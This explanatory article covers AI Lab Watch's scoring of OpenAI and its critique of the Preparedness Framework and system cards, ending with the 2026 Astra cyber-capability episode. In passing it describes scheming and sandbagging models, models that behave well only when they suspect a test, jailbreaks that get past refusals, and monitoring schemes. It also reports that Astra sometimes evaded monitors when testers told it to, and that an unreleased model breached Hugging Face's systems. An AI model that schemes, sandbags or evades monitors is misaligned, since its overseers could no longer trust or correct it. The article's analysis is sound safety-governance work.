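# AI Lab Watch's assessment of OpenAI's safety practices and governance

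## AI Lab Watch and the scores it gave OpenAI

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored leading AI companies on what they were doing to prevent their technology from causing a catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, launched it on 30 April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. A Substack blog and a series of forum posts accompanied the site. The scorecard included OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from the start. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ranked third of seven companies, with 17% of the available points.

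In those years the companies building the most capable AI systems largely wrote their own safety rules and decided what to publish about their compliance. Anyone who wanted to compare OpenAI with rivals such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to search through policies, test reports and blog posts. People in the field had talked about a public scorecard for some time, and one reader thanked Stein-Perlman for going through "the pain of actually making the site".

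AI Lab Watch was one person's project, though Michael Keenan did most of the web development. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called it unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated, and asked readers to help find it an institutional home. The assessment relied on public information, so OpenAI could not get credit for precautions it never disclosed.

When a reader asked what the site was for, Stein-Perlman answered that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that this had looked out of reach for weeks, and that the launch was largely a way to get feedback and decide whether to continue. A scorecard designed for attention would have needed a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts doing the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Stein-Perlman expected someone else to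 build such a scorecard soon.

### How the scoring worked

Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make a catastrophe less likely, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and turned them into criteria. Stein-Perlman then scored each company on each criterion, based on public evidence that the company had taken the action, grouped the criteria into categories, and assigned weights to both. A company's weighted score is the sum of its category percentages, each multiplied by that category's weight.

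The weights reflected both how much a practice currently matters for safety and how much the criteria can reveal about it, which affects how the totals should be read. Protection against theft, for example, may matter enormously but still deserve a modest weight, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

AI Lab Watch warned on its front page that its criteria were not exhaustive, that some important variables were hard to measure, and that its scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". The author endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

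### The 2024 scorecard

The first version had categories for risk assessment, deployment, training, security and internal governance, among others. Several of its criteria concerned alignment, which means making models pursue the aims their developers intend. The discussion under Stein-Perlman's announcement includes no percentage for OpenAI, but a commenter called Linch interpreted the site's ranking as making OpenAI and Anthropic the "least-bad options" based on their activities.

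Linch meant this as a complaint. A company that depends on AI sales has different incentives from an AI division inside a large technology firm with many other sources of revenue, and a list of safety activities does not reflect that difference. Neither does the later scorecard, which has no row for commercial pressure.

Anthropic's score is still on record. Around the launch, Stein-Perlman sent questions to several companies and published most of the questions as *Questions for labs*. Almost none of the companies replied. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent corrections and clarifications, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. By then, no other company, including OpenAI, had sent anything substantive. The increase was small, but it shows that a company could improve its score by corresponding with Stein-Perlman.

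### The 2025 scorecard

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a replacement scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The scorecard's content was written from scratch, as AI Lab Watch also told its blog's subscribers in *I made a new safety scorecard*. Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, designed the pages.

Scores from before and after this date are not comparable. Anthropic's score fell from 48 in 2024 to 27 in July 2025, far more because of the new criteria than because of anything Anthropic did. Internal governance, for instance, no longer had its own category. A change in OpenAI's score across the rebuild would be just as uninformative about OpenAI's conduct.

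The new scorecard had seven categories, which use three technical terms. A model is *scheming* if it pretends to be aligned while working against its developers' control. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. An *API* lets outside programs use a model that stays on the company's computers. OpenAI's results on two dates in 2025 were as follows.

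| Category | What Stein-Perlman wanted companies to do | Weight | 13 July | 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities; prepare to check how they behave when stakes are high | 27% | 32% | 34% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for scheming models, especially in use inside the company | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research on extreme risks; give outside researchers model access and mentoring | 14% | 37% | 35% |
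| Misuse prevention | Prepare to block catastrophic misuse through the API | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the world's most capable hackers | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | Disclose incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 32% | 32% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving hard | 6% | 0% | 0% |
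| **Weighted score** | | **100%** | **17%** | **18%** |

The July total works out like this:

(0.27 × 32) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.14 × 37) + (0.12 × 5) + (0.12 × 0) + (0.08 × 32) + (0.06 × 0) = 8.64 + 0.42 + 5.18 + 0.60 + 0 + 2.56 + 0 = 17.40

The same sum for September gives 9.18 + 0.63 + 4.90 + 1.08 + 0 + 2.56 + 0 = 18.35. The site displayed these as 17% and 18%. (In July it also printed an asterisk beside OpenAI's name, with no explanation next to the table.)

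OpenAI gained a little under one point over the summer. Risk assessment added 0.54, misuse prevention 0.48 and scheming 0.21, while safety research subtracted 0.28. The front page listed no reasons for the changes, but the timing suggests one for misuse prevention. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an index of the blog's last posts, lists a July piece on the tests and safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI had just released. An August piece covered companies that had begun to base their safety claims on safeguards after years of saying that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. A company that has started to build such safeguards would naturally gain points for preventing misuse, though 9% is still very low.

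Nearly all of OpenAI's July score came from testing its models, publishing safety research and disclosing risks, which are things a company can do now. Scheming, misuse, security and planning together carry 51% of the weight, but Stein-Perlman's ratings in those categories added only 1.02 points to OpenAI's score. These four categories mostly concern preparation for dangers that more capable models would bring.

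Other companies also scored poorly. In July no company got above 8% for scheming, 12% for misuse or 5% for security. A company that matched the best result in every row would have scored about 29%. OpenAI's 17% was therefore poor by Stein-Perlman's standards, but somewhat more than half of that combined best score.

Anthropic led with 27% in July and 28% in September. Three quarters of its ten-point July lead over OpenAI came from safety research (68% against 37%) and risk assessment (44% against 32%). Google DeepMind fell from 21% to 20%, and its four-point lead over OpenAI halved. OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind on risk assessment (32% against 29%) and sharing information about risks (32% against 13%), but trailed it on safety research and planning, where DeepMind had 26% and OpenAI had zero. DeepMind also received some credit in the scheming category. Meta came next, with 5% in July.

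### Objections to the scoring

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave the most detailed criticism within days of the 2024 launch. He thought the site focused too much on rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, for something presented as a guide to extreme risks in general. For example, biological weapons seemed to count for less than scheming in the scoring of risk assessment. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and partly agreed with it, but disagreed on some facts.

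The rebuilt scorecard kept the emphasis but made it explicit, with a weight of 21% for scheming and 12% for misuse. This matters very little for OpenAI, which scored close to zero in both categories. Swapping the two weights raises its July score by about a quarter of a point.

Hendrycks also objected that companies were collecting points for voluntary commitments, which are easy to break. This is a serious problem for any rating built on public documents. Yet a few days later he complained that the site gave OpenAI no credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which it had formed in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027 because the company's total was growing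 exponentially. Hendrycks answered, citing private knowledge, that OpenAI employees outside the team had been complaining that it had too much computing power.

Both could be right, since a team can have plenty of computing power now even if the pledge it relies on guarantees little in the future. But Stein-Perlman could only score the pledge, which was weak. OpenAI disbanded the team that same month.

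Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman largely agreed about security. Hendrycks said the scores seemed to be in the wrong order, with young companies ahead of Google, which has spent many years protecting valuable systems and requires basic measures, such as physical security keys, that others apply less reliably. Stein-Perlman had the same impression and asked for better criteria, since public information reveals so little about how good a company's security is. Hendrycks wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like either. In the 2025 version, DeepMind was ahead with 5%, compared with 3% for Anthropic and zero for OpenAI. Gaps that small are little evidence of whose systems are harder to break into. OpenAI's zero means only that Stein-Perlman found no public sign of preparation against the strongest attackers.

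Commenting on the 2025 announcement, Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, conveyed real information, and had no better substitute. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork. When others disagreed, Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50%, or 37% would mean, but nobody answered.

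OpenAI's 37% for safety research in July means that, in Stein-Perlman's judgement, it had earned 37% of the weighted points on the list for that category. A company with 100% would have done everything on the list. The scores are not probabilities that a company will avoid disaster, and a company at 40% is not twice as safe as one at 20%. The order of the companies within a row, and the rows where every company is near zero, are more informative than the totals. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka defended the design on roughly these grounds, saying that the numbers help people find the interesting content.

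### What other raters made of OpenAI

In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the attention-getting scorecard that Stein-Perlman had expected. The institute collected evidence on six companies and had a panel of outside experts grade them. The institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave OpenAI a D+, or 1.32 on a scale that runs up to 4.3, behind Anthropic and DeepMind. By the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI had risen to a C (2.10) and overtaken DeepMind (1.76).

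That same July, Stein-Perlman had OpenAI four points behind DeepMind. The institute's panel graded six domains, including harm that AI systems already cause, which had no counterpart among Stein-Perlman's seven categories, and governance, which Stein-Perlman had dropped as a category. The panel also had more information. Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers for the following edition used survey answers from five of the eight companies as well as public material. The panel and Stein-Perlman were equally harsh where their categories overlapped. In the same month, the panel gave OpenAI an F for existential safety and Stein-Perlman gave it zero for planning.

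OpenAI's later grades hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, raised it to a C+ (2.31), and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) returned it to a C (2.28). The letter grade changed because a C+ begins at 2.3, but the score fell by only 0.03. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted a more significant finding from the same index, that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

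SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates risk management at AI companies, gave OpenAI 33%, nearly double Stein-Perlman's figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only the policies in which companies set out which severe dangers they will look for and how they will respond, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It scores twelve of these policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI came second, one point behind Anthropic, and led on identifying and analysing risks.

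Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a policy of this kind can score well before a company has carried out any of it. They took commitments at face value, and they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy had promised. They also gave no credit for research, which made up almost a third of OpenAI's score on AI Lab Watch. The effect is clearest for Meta and DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%, while Stein-Perlman gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Meta's policy had firmer wording than DeepMind's, which used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", but Meta had far less of the testing and research that Stein-Perlman counted.

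OpenAI did best in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), where its 83% was the top score. The study checked companies against eight promises they had made to the US government, beginning in 2023, and the researchers marked each indicator yes or no. A company could get a yes for doing fairly little. Scale AI, which supplies training data, earned the point for advancing safety research with a single benchmark, and Stability AI earned one for outside testing by taking part in a public challenge. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave partial credit according to how much a company had done, and OpenAI scored 37% for safety research. Yes-or-no marks don't distinguish a large research programme from a small one, which helps explain why Meta and Microsoft both scored at least 60% in the study but 5% and 3% on AI Lab Watch.

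The study and the scorecard overlap on one subject, security. In the study, companies did especially badly on their promise to secure model weights, even under the lenient marking. This lends some support to the zeros and single-digit scores in Stein-Perlman's security category, which had the least public evidence of any part of the scorecard.

Of the four ratings, AI Lab Watch's was the most demanding about the future. It assessed what OpenAI had ready for models more dangerous than those it was selling in 2025. Readers who think such models are far off, or that preparation can wait, have a reason to prefer one of the other ratings, while those who share Stein-Perlman's worry will find the 83% figure irrelevant.

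### The end of the site

In September 2025 a notice appeared on the front page stating that Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining the website and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The blog's last post, on the companies' lobbying over regulation, is from the same month. Stein-Perlman moved on to advising on where to give money, and the forum profile under that name later read "Researching donation opportunities", with the site listed under "Previously". OpenAI's last score was 18%, on 15 September 2025, and does not reflect anything the company did afterwards.

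## Its judgement of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Half of the points OpenAI earned on the July 2025 scorecard came from risk assessment, which OpenAI conducts under its Preparedness Framework. It published the first version of the framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and the second on 15 April 2025. That month, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman judged the second version clearly better than the first but "totally inadequate", especially against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

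### How the framework works

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm. For OpenAI to track a capability, the danger it poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

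Each category has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that create an unprecedented kind of risk.

| Category | High capability | What High triggers | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without people |
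| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

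In all three categories, if a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with levels it chose in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. If the group concludes that a model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a report that lists each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

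OpenAI also named five "research categories". It studies these but does not promise to measure them at every release. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards.

### What the review praised

Stein-Perlman thought the new version had a more sensible structure. For example, it corrects how OpenAI checks its safeguards. In the first version, OpenAI planned to repeat the capability tests on the protected model. That model would look safe because it refuses most plainly worded requests, even if any user who knew a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) could still bring out the dangerous ability. OpenAI acknowledged in its change log that this method was "flawed". The second version has OpenAI test whether the safeguards hold up under attack.

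The first version had only one sentence on misalignment. OpenAI wrote that for Critical risks it would need dependable evidence that a model would not begin a task of that severity unless someone told it to. Stein-Perlman wrote that this, taken literally, would almost be enough for safety, but that OpenAI gave no idea of how to obtain the evidence and clearly was not taking the sentence seriously. The second version has a table of possible safeguards and checks. It also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, which matters because a misaligned model with access to the company's systems could do damage before release. Its testing rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents for internal use if they substantially extend what AI can do.

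The most surprising praise was for the "marginal risk" clause. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a competitor had done so. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival, but still preferred a public promise to none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards were ever inadequate.

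Fortune also contrasted the new policy with an earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas the "High" level in the second version describes what a model can do without them. Comparing the two labels therefore overstates the change.

### How safe is safe enough?

Under the framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman objected that this is not a standard. Anyone would want the risk sufficiently minimized at any level of danger, so the phrase does not help a reader tell adequate safeguards from inadequate ones. The framework partly addresses this by requiring staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing level for each safeguard. But they choose these for each release, and the framework sets no minimum.

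The biological threshold has the same fault. OpenAI defines High capability as meaningful help to "novice" actors, people with a basic technical background, that enables them to create known threats. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a trial found that the model enabled 3% of novices to succeed, the model would be well over the threshold on the first reading and far below it on the second. Neither the word "meaningful" nor the comparison with the tools of 2021 resolves this, since the comparison sets only the baseline.

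Stein-Perlman was less worried about this than the example suggests. He thought misuse through an API was relatively low-stakes, because small incidents would probably come before large ones and the company could withdraw the model. The cyber threshold worried him more because it is defined by automation, and a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could work without them.

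A related problem was that OpenAI described its security by listing principles, such as multi-factor authentication and giving staff only the access they need, which aren't enough to judge how secure a company is. Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to state which attackers it expected to withstand and to publish what happened when hired hackers tried to break in. The framework provides for independent audits with public summaries, but Stein-Perlman thought outsiders would still see little.

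### Evidence against a misaligned model

For misalignment, OpenAI listed five claims that could show a model to be safe:

- The model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It reliably applies human values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People and other AI systems watch it well enough to stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need to do damage.

OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with "one or more" of these claims. One claim may therefore be enough for a given route, and if that claim is wrong, the plan requires no other safeguard against the harm. OpenAI can require several claims, but it did not commit to doing so.

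Stein-Perlman accepted the first claim but was very concerned about the second and third, because the evidence OpenAI proposed for them was mostly good behaviour in tests or in the past use of earlier models. A scheming model could defeat such checks by misbehaving only rarely. If a model would do something catastrophic in one task out of a million, testers who ran 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet the company should expect about ten catastrophes in ten million real tasks. A model that could recognise a test would be even harder to catch.

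OpenAI's text does better on the fourth claim. To check its monitoring, OpenAI proposes that testers train a hostile agent, or play the part of one, and see whether the monitors catch it. This test does not depend on the model under examination behaving honestly. Stein-Perlman agreed that monitoring and restricted access could be good safeguards, but expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have deep methodological flaws. Nothing in the framework could confirm or refute that prediction, because it was about OpenAI's competence.

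Only the cyber category clearly requires OpenAI to make these arguments. High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls, even though a model at that level might be doing much of the company's research. Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted misalignment safeguards there too. The framework is muddled on this point. In its table of research categories, OpenAI suggests requiring a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in a tracked category, but it calls this a "potential response" and does not say when it will test for autonomy.

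### Ceilings, floors and the Critical level

A capability test shows what a model did with particular prompts and tools. Better ones may improve its performance, so the result is a lower bound on the model's capabilities, as OpenAI acknowledges. But OpenAI needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is below a threshold, and Stein-Perlman proposed getting one by adding a safety margin to the test result. If a model scores 40% where 50% would indicate danger, and better prompts and tools might add 15 points, the company should treat the model as dangerous.

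OpenAI wrote only that it would take the uncertainty into account. It proposed a "conservative upper bound" only for models that underperform on purpose. Stein-Perlman would also have accepted less testing before release in exchange for a margin of this kind, since OpenAI had rushed its tests to avoid delaying a launch.

Stein-Perlman wrote in the review that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. The framework does include a response, which is to halt work, but it lacks a standard for resuming. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

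### Old promises and the last word

Stein-Perlman's distrust came partly from OpenAI's record on the first version, in which it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored that commitment. Under the second version, outside evaluation takes place if OpenAI decides a release warrants it, which Stein-Perlman called "weaker but more honest".

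OpenAI had also promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrow task, and it can reveal abilities that prompting does not. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored this promise too. The second version of the framework calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Judging whether OpenAI's published tests come close to measuring a model's full ability requires looking at its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

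Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. The framework's text largely supports this for the Safety Advisory Group, since leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes every final decision and may act without the group. However, the framework allows the board to reverse a decision. Stein-Perlman did not expect the board to object and succeed, which is a judgement about its members. The group may also have lost its staff support. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputed this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

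### OpenAI's reasons, and a different critic

OpenAI said it updated the framework in 2025 to prepare for stronger models. Until then it had considered its models safe in the tracked areas because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm, but it would soon have to rely on safeguards instead. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests. OpenAI said it had reduced the risk levels to "two clear thresholds" tied to specific commitments, dropping "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions.

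The framework also contains a partial reply to the charge of vagueness. OpenAI calls its lists of safeguards illustrative and says that many of the techniques need more research. That is a fair reason not to fix the safeguards in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving out how much risk OpenAI would accept, since a company can state its tolerance before it knows how to meet it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. The first version had set the Critical threshold for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed a society-wide response and did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz agreed that society had a part to play, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

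Stein-Perlman thought dropping persuasion seemed right, but worried somewhat about manipulation and deception by models. The two also differed on dangers nobody has yet identified. Mowshowitz complained that the framework covers only threats OpenAI can name and measure. The first version had a category for "unknown unknowns", but Stein-Perlman was glad it was removed, because it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz's worry is reasonable, but keeping an empty category would not have addressed it.

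### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another policy to satisfy new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so the new policy supplements it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses two of Stein-Perlman's objections. OpenAI now says that it includes "appropriate safety margins" when it judges risk, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It does not say how large the margins are. It also describes three levels of "loss of control", based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive, so misalignment is no longer tied to cyber capability. But OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory and does not set a specific response for each level.

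OpenAI has restored manipulation as a category, which Mowshowitz might have wanted, but it has no settled way to assess manipulation and prefers to monitor it after release. On biology, OpenAI repeated its sentence about novices almost word for word. The difference between 0.01% and 100% remains as unresolved as it was in 2025.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Stein-Perlman had thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high". An OpenAI model reached it less than seventeen months later.

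On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the finding about Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

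OpenAI only partly complied with its framework's requirement to halt. After the breach, it stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. In August it also paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the Critical level, and that by then its new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. But it announced those requirements in blog posts when the model already existed, and it had expected to update the framework before then. This bears out Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do.

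In a 2025 forum discussion, a unilateral pause by OpenAI was described as "not on the table". If that meant a pause of any kind, it proved wrong, because OpenAI slowed its own work, which it says was very expensive and caused substantial delay. But the main pause lasted two weeks, and the release came less than four weeks after the first warning. Nobody has yet seen OpenAI stop for long while its rivals continue.

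Some of the new measures are more specific than anything in the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that alert staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

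The same post shows a gap that the review had missed. Stein-Perlman had welcomed the framework's coverage of internal deployment, but the framework required misalignment safeguards only for "large-scale" internal use. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every training or testing run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools.

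For the release itself, OpenAI used its earlier wording again, judging that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say in that post what rate would have been too low.

The evidence on alignment was also largely the kind that Stein-Perlman had discounted. In simulations that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a real improvement in behaviour, though it does not rule out that Astra behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's favour, its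 plan combined alignment training with monitoring and isolation, and required a model to pass alignment tests before internal use, so one mistaken argument would not necessarily make the whole plan fail.

OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026. Posts in its *Safety* newsroom from 7 October to 9 November include an updated specification of how its models should behave and an account of how it detects misalignment, but no new framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release.

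## Its judgement of OpenAI's safety test reports and disclosure

OpenAI's framework leaves so much to the judgement of its leadership that outsiders depend on what the company publishes about each model. Stein-Perlman thought it published too little, and in 2025 gave it 32% for sharing information about risks. In 2024 he mostly criticized OpenAI for staying silent. By 2025 it was publishing long reports, and he objected that their conclusions did not follow from their results.

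### Questions without answers

About a dozen of the questions that Stein-Perlman sent to companies in spring 2024 were for OpenAI alone. In *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI had to share dangerous models with Microsoft, which the Preparedness Framework does not bind. Stein-Perlman also asked what staff would do during a safety pause and whether OpenAI was financially prepared for one. OpenAI had promised to test models "before, during, and after training", and Stein-Perlman asked how it was possible to test a model before training it.

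OpenAI had not replied when Stein-Perlman published the list of questions a week later. Stein-Perlman had already searched OpenAI's public documents for most of this information without finding it, which is more telling than a week's silence towards the author of a new website, which proves little. OpenAI later answered one question in its second framework, which covers models used only inside the company. In August 2026, it partly answered the question about a pause by slowing its work on Astra.

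In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. This challenged a common belief in AI safety that METR regularly saw new models before their release. Stein-Perlman listed OpenAI's current outside evaluation as "Currently nothing". In February 2023 OpenAI had written that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would say more that year. Stein-Perlman did not believe it had done so.

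OpenAI had used outside red-teamers, but Stein-Perlman did not accept them as a substitute for an evaluation team. In red-teaming, several specialists each spend perhaps ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. An evaluation team uses a standard set of tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Stein-Perlman also wanted evaluators to have deeper access than customers, for example to a version without safety filters. If evaluators with that access still can't produce anything dangerous, users are less likely to.

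One reader reported asking an employee of one of the companies about this. The employee said that outside evaluators were "very slow" and that the company was far better at bringing out its models' abilities. That may well have been true, but the other reason for outside testing is public accountability, which a company cannot provide by testing itself.

### The scorecard that was not updated

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)" scorecard showing the risk level in every tracked category, before and after safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that the model did not score above Medium in any category.

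Stein-Perlman tracked later changes to the GPT-4o page through archived copies. The copy from 24 July was much like the original. By 26 July OpenAI had added a section called "Risk Scorecard", labelled "Updated May 8, 2024", which gave a single overall rating of medium. In a forum comment about a week later, Stein-Perlman objected that this was not what OpenAI had promised, and that the company had still published nothing about how it tested the model. Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for following its framework, and thought it would probably have been fine for the company to admit it was behind schedule and give a plan for catching up.

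Five days after the comment, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o with test results and a rating for each category. Stein-Perlman added a note saying it was "most of what I wanted" but gave little detail about the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI therefore kept most of its promise, but did so nearly three months after the public began using the model.

### The biological tests

Stein-Perlman's most developed criticism came in June 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For OpenAI, it mainly discusses o3, a model released that April. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes four biological tests, some of them run on "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained to answer even dangerous requests.

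| Test | Task | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Give sensitive information about five stages of making a biological weapon | None reported | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage |
| Virology | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions about failed experiments | Average 40% | All models scored above 40% |
| ProtocolQA | Answer 108 open questions about faulty laboratory procedures | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | One version of o3 did not fall below 42%; none reached 54% |
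| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that are obscure without hands-on experience | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | o3 and o4-mini beat 63%; none beat 80% |

OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have put the models at the High level. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain how it got from the scores to "on the cusp", or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

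ProtocolQA illustrates the problem. OpenAI gave the model published laboratory procedures with a serious error inserted, described the failed result, and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. Every version passed if OpenAI's rule was that a safe model must score below the expert consensus of 54%, but the helpful-only version of o3 with internet access failed if the limit was the median expert's 42%. That version is the closest to what an attacker would have after getting round the model's refusals. The best score on this test in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published two months earlier, was 28%.

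Neither rule would answer OpenAI's question, which was about novices. A model could be worse than a PhD scientist at repairing an experiment and still greatly help someone who has never run one. OpenAI reported no trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without o3.

However, Stein-Perlman overstated the results. According to the post, o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on every test after the first. In fact, most versions scored below both expert baselines on ProtocolQA, and on tacit knowledge the models beat a strong individual but not the consensus. These scores still don't rule out a dangerous capability, which was Stein-Perlman's main point.

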